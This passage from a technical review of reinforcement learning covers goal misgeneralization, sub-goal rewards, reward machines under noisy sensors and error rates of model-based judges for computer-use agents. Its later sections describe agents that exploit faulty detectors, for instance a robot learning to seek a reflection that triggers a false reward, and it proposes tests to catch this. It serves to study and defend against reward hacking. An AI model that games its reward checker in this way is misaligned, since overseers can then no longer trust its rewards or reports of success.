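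Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem to this effect in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If the share of training levels that separate the two goals is at most $\varepsilon$, some policy that training would accept pursues the wrong goal perfectly. The average return gives no reason to reject this policy, but the theorem doesn't establish that training will find it.

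They also rebuilt keys and chests and measured the misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues had only described. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while levels that separated the goals had 10 keys and 3 chests. Again, only chests earned a reward. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels continued to misgeneralize until about 10% of those levels separated the goals. Below that share, they opened chests competently on ordinary levels but collected too many keys on levels that separated the goals. In a simpler maze, where a mouse has to find cheese that usually lies on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, a game in which agents learn to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin that normally lies there. The share needed evidently depends on the task, but having a sub-goal doesn't explain the difference,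 because a maze with no sub-goal, in which the cheese usually lies in one corner, also needed about 10%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for the worst case instead of the average. They measure a policy's regret separately in each level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the level and $V$ the expected return. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. The key-fetching robot has no regret in any building with a locked door and a regret of 0.12 where the door is open, so the adversary keeps choosing open doors until the robot stops fetching the key.

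If the agent can see which level it is in, one policy can be best in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum is guaranteed a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets later. The bound weakens if the agent can't see what matters, for example if the robot has to choose a route before it can see the door.

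In practice, the adversary has to estimate regret, and in keys and chests this estimate can be wrong. The estimate is the highest return any agent has achieved in a level minus the current agent's average. In levels with only three chests, agents seldom reach a high return by luck, so the method underestimates both the maximum and the regret. With this estimate, the most advanced adversary did worse than ordinary random training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it the exact maximum, it prevented misgeneralization even if only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But computing the exact maximum meant evaluating 21,600 possible orders of collection for each small maze, which would be infeasible for most real tasks.

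If no training level separates the goals, the adversary has no such level to select. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the adversary edit levels to create one, but someone must first provide the right kind of edit.

Earlier attempts used other sources of information about the goal. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was in or near one corner. They then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the agent's attempts in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, trained a reward model on those preferences, and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes. They tried ten sizes for the region that held the cheese during training, and the method improved test results for seven of them. It didn't help when the cheese was always in the corner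 itself. Armstrong and colleagues had an agent explore unfamiliar CoinRun levels without rewards and form two guesses about its goal, and a person picked the right one. The agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent.

### A useless key in front of a language model

Language models have learned what keys are for before they attempt such a task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, in grids much like the courier's building. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The prompt explained what the key and door meant, but the model had no training on the task.

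When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%. Of its moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% went towards the key.

In a third grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, one of them past a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A model with no preference would take each route about half the time, so the key seems to have attracted it.

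These results resemble the keys-and-chests example, but the effect is weaker. In most runs without a door, the model ignored the key. When it did go for the key, the cause can't have been a reward for keys in these grids, because the model never trained on them. The cause may be text in which keys usually matter, or a prompt that explains what a key does. Larger models may ignore the key more often, but Arghal and colleagues ran these tests on only one model.

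### Whether sub-goal rewards make the problem worse

There are good arguments for and against the view that sub-goal rewards make an agent more likely to pursue the sub-goal when it no longer serves the task. One argument for it is that the agent learns to value the sub-goal first. A robot given a bonus for getting a key learns to value the key long before it makes its first delivery, and that early learning may persist.

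*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents for equally long to reach a different object. Afterwards, they put 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

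The agents continued to favour features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. These results are relevant to the suggestion of fading out a progress reward during training, because the preference it created can remain after the reward is gone.

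The comparison with sub-goals is loose, though, because a red cross was not a step towards the second goal. In the runs Brown and Young analysed here, the old object was also absent from the second stage, so a preference for it never put agents at a disadvantage. A courier robot would keep meeting the key after its bonus had gone, and each needless trip would waste time. That might be enough for the robot to unlearn the habit, provided some of the doors were open.

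*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding a sub-goal can lead to very bad behaviour even in a perfect learner. In its three-state example, the agent waits in a common state for a long time, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, collects a large reward in the terminal state, and goes back to waiting. It can also choose to stay in the instrumental state. Suppose the large reward is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. The intended cycle then earns about 1 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of 5, the agent will stay there, because doing so earns 5 per step under the faulty reward. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

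Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind is enough to cause the failure when the final reward is large and the wait is long. This is reward misspecification rather than misgeneralization, because the agent maximises exactly the reward it was given, but a robot that stands holding the key all day looks the same in either case. The failure also requires that the agent can keep collecting reward for the sub-goal, which a one-time bonus or potential-based shaping prevents.

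By contrast, the keys-and-chests environment shows that agents can overvalue a sub-goal even when it carries no reward. With only a task reward, the agent has to infer the key's value from what usually follows, and it can easily learn that keys are good in general. An explicit sub-goal reward lets the designer specify when the key matters. The key bonus can apply only while the door is locked, or a reward machine can move straight from "no key yet" to "door open" when the robot finds the door open. A hierarchical policy can also keep "fetch the key" as a separate option and not call it when the key isn't needed. Neither approach helps much unless some of the training buildings have open doors, because otherwise the condition never affects the robot's reward.

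Comparisons of sparse rewards with dense ones, which reward progress along the way, have had mixed results. In *SA-VLA* (2026), robot control models fine-tuned with dense rewards learned faster and more steadily than those fine-tuned with sparse ones, including on changed spatial layouts to which the models had not adapted. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) found that agents coped best with moved goals and unfamiliar wall textures when they switched from a sparse to a dense reward within the first third of training. These agents did better than those given only one kind throughout. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), by contrast, cites work in which agents with dense rewards learned faster but overfitted to the added reward terms, while agents with a sparse reward for finishing quickly often ended up with higher success rates.

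All of these comparisons measure how well agents performed, not which goal they pursued when they failed. No published experiment appears to have trained agents with and without a sub-goal reward in the same environment and then tested them where the sub-goal was useless. It is therefore unknown whether the reward makes agents more likely to pursue a sub-goal that no longer helps with the task. The theory gives no reason to expect the same answer for every kind of sub-goal reward.

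The missing experiment would take little compute, since an ordinary training run of keys and chests took Abdel Sadek and colleagues about an hour on one graphics processor. A researcher could train one group of agents with rewards for chests only, another with a small bonus for each key and a third with potential-based shaping, all on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. Testing all three on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests would show which group collects the most surplus keys. The bonus would have to be small enough that collecting surplus keys still doesn't increase an agent's overall return, since otherwise the second group would only be following its reward. The groups should also be equally good at the training levels, or a difference in skill could be mistaken for a difference in goals.

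### Three tests for the courier robot

The same approach works for a trained robot whose goals are in doubt. Each of these tests changes one fact about the building, and the sensors are accurate throughout. Returns count only the delivery, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Change to the building | Robot that pursues the delivery | Robot that pursues the key |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open. The desk is 40 steps away, or 60 by way of the key. | Goes straight through: 0.67 | Fetches the key, then delivers: 0.55 |
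| The door is locked and the key is far away. A side corridor reaches the desk in 50 steps, the key route in 90. | Takes the corridor: 0.61 | Fetches the key, then delivers: 0.40 |
| The key is behind glass. The side corridor still reaches the desk in 50 steps. | Takes the corridor: 0.61 | Stays at the glass until time runs out: 0 |

If the robot trained with a key bonus, the tester first has to work out which behaviour its reward favours. In the first test, as calculated above, any bonus over about 0.15 makes the detour the best policy. In the second, where the robot reaches the key on step 60, the bonus must exceed 0.37 for the detour to be best. If a robot trained with a bonus of 0.2 fetches the key in both tests, it is doing what its reward favours in the first but misgeneralizing in the second.

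If a robot with a hierarchical policy goes to fetch the key when the door is already open, a record of which option was running shows where to look for the fault. If the high level called "fetch the key", the fault is in the high level. If it called "go through the door" and the robot walked to the key anyway, the fault is in the low level. This could easily happen, because in training that option only ever started with the robot already holding the key.

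In the second test, the high level has to choose between the two routes by comparing their expected returns. If it picks the key, its estimates are worth checking. It may never have learned the expected return of the corridor, or the low level's pseudo-reward for getting the key may have leaked into its estimates. MAXQ avoids this leak by keeping two separate completion functions. If the pseudo-reward has leaked, the high level is choosing reasonably based on wrong estimates, and retraining it won't help unless the leak is fixed.

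Results from the glass test need more careful interpretation. Ordering the robot to fetch the key once is an understandable mistake if the high level couldn't tell that the key was out of reach, but repeating the order after a failure is a fault of the high level. If "fetch the key" ends only when the robot holds the key, however, the high level never gets to choose again. The problem is then the option's termination condition, and a time limit or letting the high level choose again at every step would fix it. A tester can't distinguish these faults in a flat policy, because only the robot's path can be observed.

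Opening the door and removing the key from the building is one control that makes the results easier to interpret. If the robot then delivers promptly, it can cope with open doors, so its earlier detours had another cause. If it can't find its way, the problem is a loss of skill.

Another control measures how often an agent would collect an object by accident. Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard agent on 50,000 CoinRun levels with the coin moved, and it collected the coin in 59.1% of them. A baseline that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.5%, so most of the coins the agent collected were just in its way. For the courier, the key should lie well off the direct route, and the tester should know how often a robot that ignores keys would pick it up by chance.

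A third option is to use Arghal and colleagues' grid, which has two equal routes, and place a key on one of them. If the robot prefers the route with the key, the preference doesn't hurt its performance there, but it may be an early sign of trouble in buildings where it would. Which goal an agent learns can depend on chance, so all the tests should include several separately trained robots, not only the best one.

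The returns in the table are also the same for every failed delivery, whatever damage the robot does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. A robot that stands at the glass all day leaves the parcel where it was, which is no worse than having no robot. A robot that smashes the glass does worse than having no robot, but both robots score zero when only deliveries count.

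### What partial credit can hide

Many evaluations give partial credit for sub-goals, so that an agent that nearly succeeds scores higher than one that never gets started. In tests that separate a sub-goal from the task, partial credit can reward the fault the tests are meant to find, which is pursuing the sub-goal when the task doesn't require it. Suppose a robot earns a third of the marks each for holding the key, passing the door and delivering the parcel. If the door is already open, the robot doesn't need the key but still earns a third of the marks for holding it.

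| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 0 | 100 |
| Passes the door | 95 | 80 |
| Delivers the parcel | 90 | 60 |
| Average score with partial credit | 62% | 80% |

The average rises by 18 points while the number of deliveries falls by a third. A perfect robot would ignore the key, so it could score at most 67%. Real agents also skipped sub-goals in many successful runs on the web tasks.

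Counting a sub-goal as complete once the robot has reached a later stage corrects the order of the two scores in the table, raising the earlier one to 93% and leaving the later one at 80%. But it doesn't help where the key is needed. Suppose a robot gets the key, passes the door and delivers in 60 of 100 buildings with locked doors, and never gets the key in the other 40. Its score is 60%. After further training, it gets the key in all 100, passes the door in 70 and delivers in 40. Its score rises to 70%, although it makes 20 fewer deliveries.

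Arghal and colleagues observed a small shift of this kind in the grid with two equal routes. They scored the model on each move, giving it partial credit for moves that lay on a shortest path. With the useless key in place, the share of such moves rose from 74.3% to 76.0%, while the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 75.5% to 71.4%. With about 100 runs in each condition, chance could explain the four-point drop in the success rate. Still, anyone who looked only at the per-move score would conclude that the key had done no harm.

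Measuring only completed tasks can also mislead. In the first courier test, a robot that fetches the useless key before delivering the parcel completes every task, and so does one that walks straight through the open door. Only the number of keys fetched or the 20 extra steps distinguishes the two.

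## Tests with unreliable sub-goal detection

The three courier tests above changed the building but kept the sensors accurate. In practice, sensors make mistakes. Every sub-goal reward depends on a detector, which may be a sensor, a rule in a program or another model. For the courier, a camera might be used to detect whether the gripper holds the key.

Random mistakes in the final reward do limited harm. Suppose a program checks for a delivery once, at the end of each episode, and is wrong at random 10% of the time. A robot that delivers with probability $p$ then receives an average reward of $0.1 + 0.8p$. The noise slows learning, but a robot that delivers more often still earns more.

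A mistake in detecting a sub-goal also affects the robot's later behaviour and rewards. If the camera misses the key, the reward machine stays in the "no key yet" stage. If the policy takes the stage as input, the robot then keeps searching for a key it already holds. Even if the robot opens the door and delivers the parcel, the machine gives no reward, because it rewards deliveries only from the "door open" stage. If the camera detects a key that isn't there, the robot receives the bonus and goes to a door it can't open.

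Small error rates also compound. With 95% accuracy per stage and independent errors, a detector judges all five stages of a task correctly about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$), and all ten stages of a longer task about 60% of the time. Errors with a shared cause, such as a dirty lens, tend to fall in the same episodes, so more episodes have none. The five-stage figure lies between 75% and 95% however the errors are related. A sensor that reports at every step has many more chances to fail. If it raises false alarms independently on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%.

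### The coffee task as a reward machine

Parac, Nodari and colleagues, in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define a reward machine as

$$\langle U, \mathcal{P}, \delta^u, \delta^r, u_0, u_A, u_R \rangle.$$

The set $U$ contains the stages, and $\mathcal{P}$ lists the possible events. The function $\delta^u$ gives the next stage from the current stage and the latest events, and $\delta^r$ gives the reward for that move. The machine starts in $u_0$ and ends in $u_A$ (success) or $u_R$ (failure). A separate labelling function $\mathcal{L}(s,a,s')$ lists the events that occur when action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to $s'$.

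Their main example is the coffee-then-office task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, set in a 12-by-9 grid.

| Stage | At the coffee machine | At the office | At a decoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no coffee | Move to $u_1$ | Stay | Move to $u_R$ |
| $u_1$: has coffee | Stay | Move to $u_A$, reward 1 | Move to $u_R$ |

Suppose the agent steps onto the coffee machine and reaches the office three steps later. The labelling function outputs {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, and the corresponding stages are $u_1$, $u_1$, $u_1$, $u_A$. If one cell holds both the coffee machine and the office, the reward machine goes directly from $u_0$ to $u_A$.

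### Keeping a belief about the stage

Even an accurate sensor can leave the task's current stage uncertain. Suppose 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, and the sensor is right 99% of the time in every cell. If the agent visits each cell 100 times, the sensor will on average report coffee correctly 198 times and wrongly 106 times, so only about 65% of its coffee reports will be correct.

The agent that Parac and colleagues designed therefore keeps a probability for each stage, called its belief, and updates it at every step:

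$$\tilde u_{t+1}(u) = \sum_{u'} \;\sum_{L:\,\delta^u(u',L)=u} P(L)\,\tilde u_t(u').$$

$P(L)$ is the probability that exactly the events in $L$ occurred. After one report of coffee, the belief is 65% for "has coffee" and 35% for "no coffee". The policy receives these probabilities along with the agent's position, so it can learn to visit another coffee machine when the first report is too uncertain.

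This way of tracking the stage comes from earlier work. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods. The agents received the true reward during training, so detection errors affected only their information about the stage.

The simplest method treats any event with a probability above 50% as certain. In a gold-mining task, the detector gave one cell of worthless pyrite a 60% chance of holding gold. The agent typically dug there and went straight to the depot. In a driving task, an agent that reversed into a junction couldn't see the traffic light. Because the light was red less than half the time, the method always assumed no violation had occurred, so the agent learned to reverse through the junction even on red.

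The belief update above avoids that problem but treats every reading as independent evidence. If a cell has a 30% chance of holding gold, digging twice raises the belief to 51%, and digging $k$ times raises it to $1 - 0.7^k$, even though the cell either has gold or it doesn't. Agents therefore dug in the same place repeatedly. In a cleaning task, each chore had a one-third chance of being done already, which the agent could check only by entering the kitchen. After ten steps outside, its belief that a given chore was done had reached 98%, and it never went in.

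The third method trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the stage from the whole history. It performed about as well as a perfect detector in all four environments. However, someone has to supply the true stages during training.

Parac and colleagues do not use true stages and accept the double counting. In their example, three readings at the same coffee machine raise the belief from 65% to 88% and then 96%. They saw little practical effect from this. If a sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next, a second reading adds evidence. Double counting does more harm when one cause, such as a misleading reflection, produces the same error every time.

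An inflated belief could be costly here, because the reward also comes from the belief:

$$r_t = \big[\tilde u_{t+1}(u_A) - \tilde u_t(u_A)\big] - \big[\tilde u_{t+1}(u_R) - \tilde u_t(u_R)\big].$$

The agent earns reward when the belief in success rises, whether or not it has succeeded.

### Learning the machine from noisy histories

Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine. From each noisy history it draws ten definite ones, deciding at random, according to the detected probabilities, whether each event occurred. If coffee has a probability of 0.65 at some step, usually about six or seven of the ten will include it. A logic program then searches for the machine that minimises the sum of its size and a penalty for each history it misclassifies. Frequent histories carry larger penalties, so the program can treat a rare one as a sensor error instead of adding a stage to account for it.

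A rare history can also be genuine, because a trained agent mostly repeats one route and the other valid routes disappear from the data. Prob-IRM therefore adds examples generated from the previous reward machine, which made learning much faster on one of the harder tasks.

The agent must still always know whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded or failed. The method compares this outcome with the final belief. If an episode succeeds when the belief in success is only 10%, the error is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. When the average error passes 0.6, the program learns a new machine and policy training restarts from scratch.

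Prob-IRM also adds shaping rewards, which sped up learning on the coffee task. A stage's potential is the number of stages minus the number of arrows between it and success, and the agent's potential is the average of the stages' potentials, weighted by its belief about which stage it is in. The effect of shaping depends on which arrows the machine has. In the hand-made coffee machine, the direct arrow from $u_0$ to $u_A$ puts both unfinished stages one arrow from success, so fetching the coffee earns no shaping reward.

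### Results with noisy sensors

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three tasks in the office grid and three in a continuous world, where the agent is a ball that must touch moving balls of particular colours. The sensor for the first sub-goal had a confidence of 100%, 90% or 80%. They compared Prob-IRM with an earlier learner that ignores noise and with a recurrent network that has no reward machine.

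| Task | Prob-IRM | Learner that ignores noise | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at every level | Good only without noise | Never reliable |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved at every level | Good only without noise | Failed |
| Four places in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, weaker at 80% | Good only without noise | Failed |
| Three colours in order | Solved at every level | Good only without noise | Much slower |
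| Three colours, order partly free | Solved at every level | Good only without noise | Solved, but slower |
| Four colours in order | Solved at every level | Failed even without noise | No progress |

Prob-IRM usually ended up performing about as well as an agent given a correct hand-made machine, though on several tasks it took longer because it had to learn the machine first. The learner that ignores noise is a more useful comparison than the recurrent network. It did well on five tasks without noise and got worse on all five when noise was added, whereas the recurrent network failed on the office tasks even with perfect sensors.

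The noise is milder than the 80% confidence figure suggests. Confidence here is the chance that a report is true. Because coffee machines are rare, a sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time in every cell to reach 80% confidence. Such a sensor misses a coffee machine about once in 200 visits, so the main results mostly show the effect of false alarms and provide little evidence about missed sub-goals.

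Harder tests gave mixed results. With noise on all three sensors in the coffee task, the learned machine beat the hand-made one. False reports of coffee and the office gradually pushed the hand-made machine's belief towards success, and an episode stops once the belief in the two final stages reaches 50%. A machine that is correct with perfect sensors therefore isn't necessarily the best with poor ones. When trained classifiers replaced the artificial sensors, neither machine led to a fully successful agent, and the learned one did slightly worse. The decoration classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, averaged only 0.59 out of 1.

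Task length was a clearer limit. At 80% confidence, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places, began to struggle at four and did very badly at five. Parac and colleagues explain that successful histories without errors become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. Computing time also grew, with the search for the machine taking an average of 27% of the running time on the four-place task at 80% confidence, compared with 2% at 90%.

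Learning a reward machine from successful histories has another weakness that better sensors would not fix. If the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, "reach the office" fits every successful history, and the learned reward machine leaves out the coffee. This causes no trouble until another route opens and the agent can earn the reward without getting coffee.

### Machines without a separate detector

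Some recent methods remove the labelling function. Krug and Neider let the machine's transitions test the environment's state directly, for example by checking whether a coordinate lies in a certain range. This saves the designer from writing a detector, but the state must still be accurate. When their method learns the machine, the result must match every recorded counterexample, so a single false reading could make it wrong.

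Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer both the reward machine and the labelling function from the behaviour of an agent that already does the task well. They observe no rewards, events or stages. Suppose a courier in a corridor sometimes turns left and sometimes right, depending on where it has been. Since its position is the same each time, the different histories must have led to different stages. Each such pair of histories rules out some machines, and a solver looks for one that fits all the constraints.

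Histories longer than $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps provably add no further constraints, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest allowed number of stages. For 108 cells and four stages, this bound is 1,728 steps, so another version of the method requests longer histories only as needed. The method assumes a known environment with finitely many states and exact knowledge of how the agent acts after each history. It was demonstrated in grid worlds and does not address faulty sensors.

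### Error rates of model-based checkers

For language-model agents, the detector is often another model. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without extra training, detected sub-goals in their driving task nearly as well as a network trained for it. Computer tasks are harder to check because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of screenshots.

For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labelled every step of agents' runs on 305 computer tasks. Each task had an average of 9.2 sub-goals that must be completed in order. The best model-based judge assessed 94.1% of sub-goals correctly, close to the 95.6% agreement between two people. If its errors were independent, it would judge every sub-goal of an average task correctly only about 57% of the time.

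The same judge was much worse at deciding whether a step made progress, scoring 74.7 out of 100 against 94.1 for people. It also missed many impossible sub-goals, marking 5.1% of cases as infeasible while people marked 15.3%. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise reports lower agreement with people on the process than on the final outcome. A reward for finished sub-goals is therefore based on more reliable judgments than a reward for steps that look helpful.

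*OpenComputer* (2026) shows errors compounding in real data. On 120 tasks, a model-based judge matched human judgments on 92.2% of individual requirements but on only 95 whole tasks (79%). Programs that read the application's internal state matched them on 97.3% of requirements and 113 tasks (94%). Many of the judge's errors involved tiny visual differences, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two. In a separate trial on 450 simple tasks, 76 of the checking programs were at fault, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of them.

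A checker's overall accuracy doesn't distinguish false passes from false rejections. *D3-Gym* (2026) used a judge to select training tasks. The judge made four errors in 52 cases, all rejections of good work, so the only loss was a few usable tasks. *PROBE* (2026) used a judge in a training reward to detect broken rules. The judge found violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. It raised 121 false alarms and missed four real violations. False passes are especially dangerous in a sub-goal reward because the agent can learn to repeat whatever produced them.

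### How designers limit the damage

One remedy is to correct the reward for known error rates, as *PROBE* suggests. Its judge flagged about 90% of real violations and 73% of innocent cases. Subtracting 0.73 from each verdict (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise) and dividing by 0.17, the difference between the two rates, gives values that average 1 for real violations and 0 for innocent cases. But the division multiplies the noise by nearly six, so the correction is practical only for a checker clearly better than chance.

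*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a system that accepts a success only if the judge confirms it on every one of several queries. With three independent queries, a false-pass rate of 10% would fall to 0.1%, but a miss rate of 10% would rise to 27%. Queries to the same model probably share many errors, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller. Another system retrains its judge on the agent's latest runs to keep up with new behaviour. Keeping a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time is still an open problem, according to the survey.

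As *OSReward* (2026) stresses, a checker should also verify whether the environment reached the goal, rather than rely on the agent's claim that it did.

Designers can also give the checker less influence. In MiRA, a web-agent method that rewards progress through sub-goals, Wang, Gooding and colleagues train a separate critic on final success alone, so the checker's mistakes affect training only through the added progress reward. They also compare completed sub-goals with final success, but this comparison can't distinguish the checker's errors from badly chosen sub-goals.

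### What robustness tests should vary

A tester can control what the courier's detector reports and count deliveries with a separate sensor that plays no part in the reward.

| Fault | Change to make | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sub-goal | Suppress the report when the robot picks up the key | Whether it tries the door or keeps searching for a key |
| False sub-goal | Report the key while the gripper is empty | Whether it goes back for the key when the door won't open |
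| Error the robot can cause | Train it in a building where a reflection looks like the key to the camera | Whether false reports become more common during training |

The tester should vary the stage at which sub-goals are missed or falsely detected, and whether the error lasts for one reading or the whole episode. A robot may recover easily from a single missed report but not from a camera that never recognises the key. Testing only with independent random errors would also hide the double counting that kept the cleaning agent out of the kitchen.

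To find out whether the robot causes errors, the tester has to compare the rate of false reports before and after training. Adding random errors can't test this, because they occur equally often whatever the robot does. Suppose the camera wrongly reports the key on 1% of steps when the robot moves at random, and on 15% after training. The original accuracy figure then no longer applies. *PROBE* includes a check of this kind, which tracks how often the judge raises a flag at successive points in training.

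A rising rate of false reports may mean that the robot is exploiting the camera, or only that the reflection lies on the way to the desk. To find out, the tester can train a second robot in the same building, using a perfect key detector for its reward and leaving the faulty camera running only for comparison. If the camera produces as many false reports for the second robot, the route explains them. If it produces far fewer, the first robot has probably learned to seek out the reflection.
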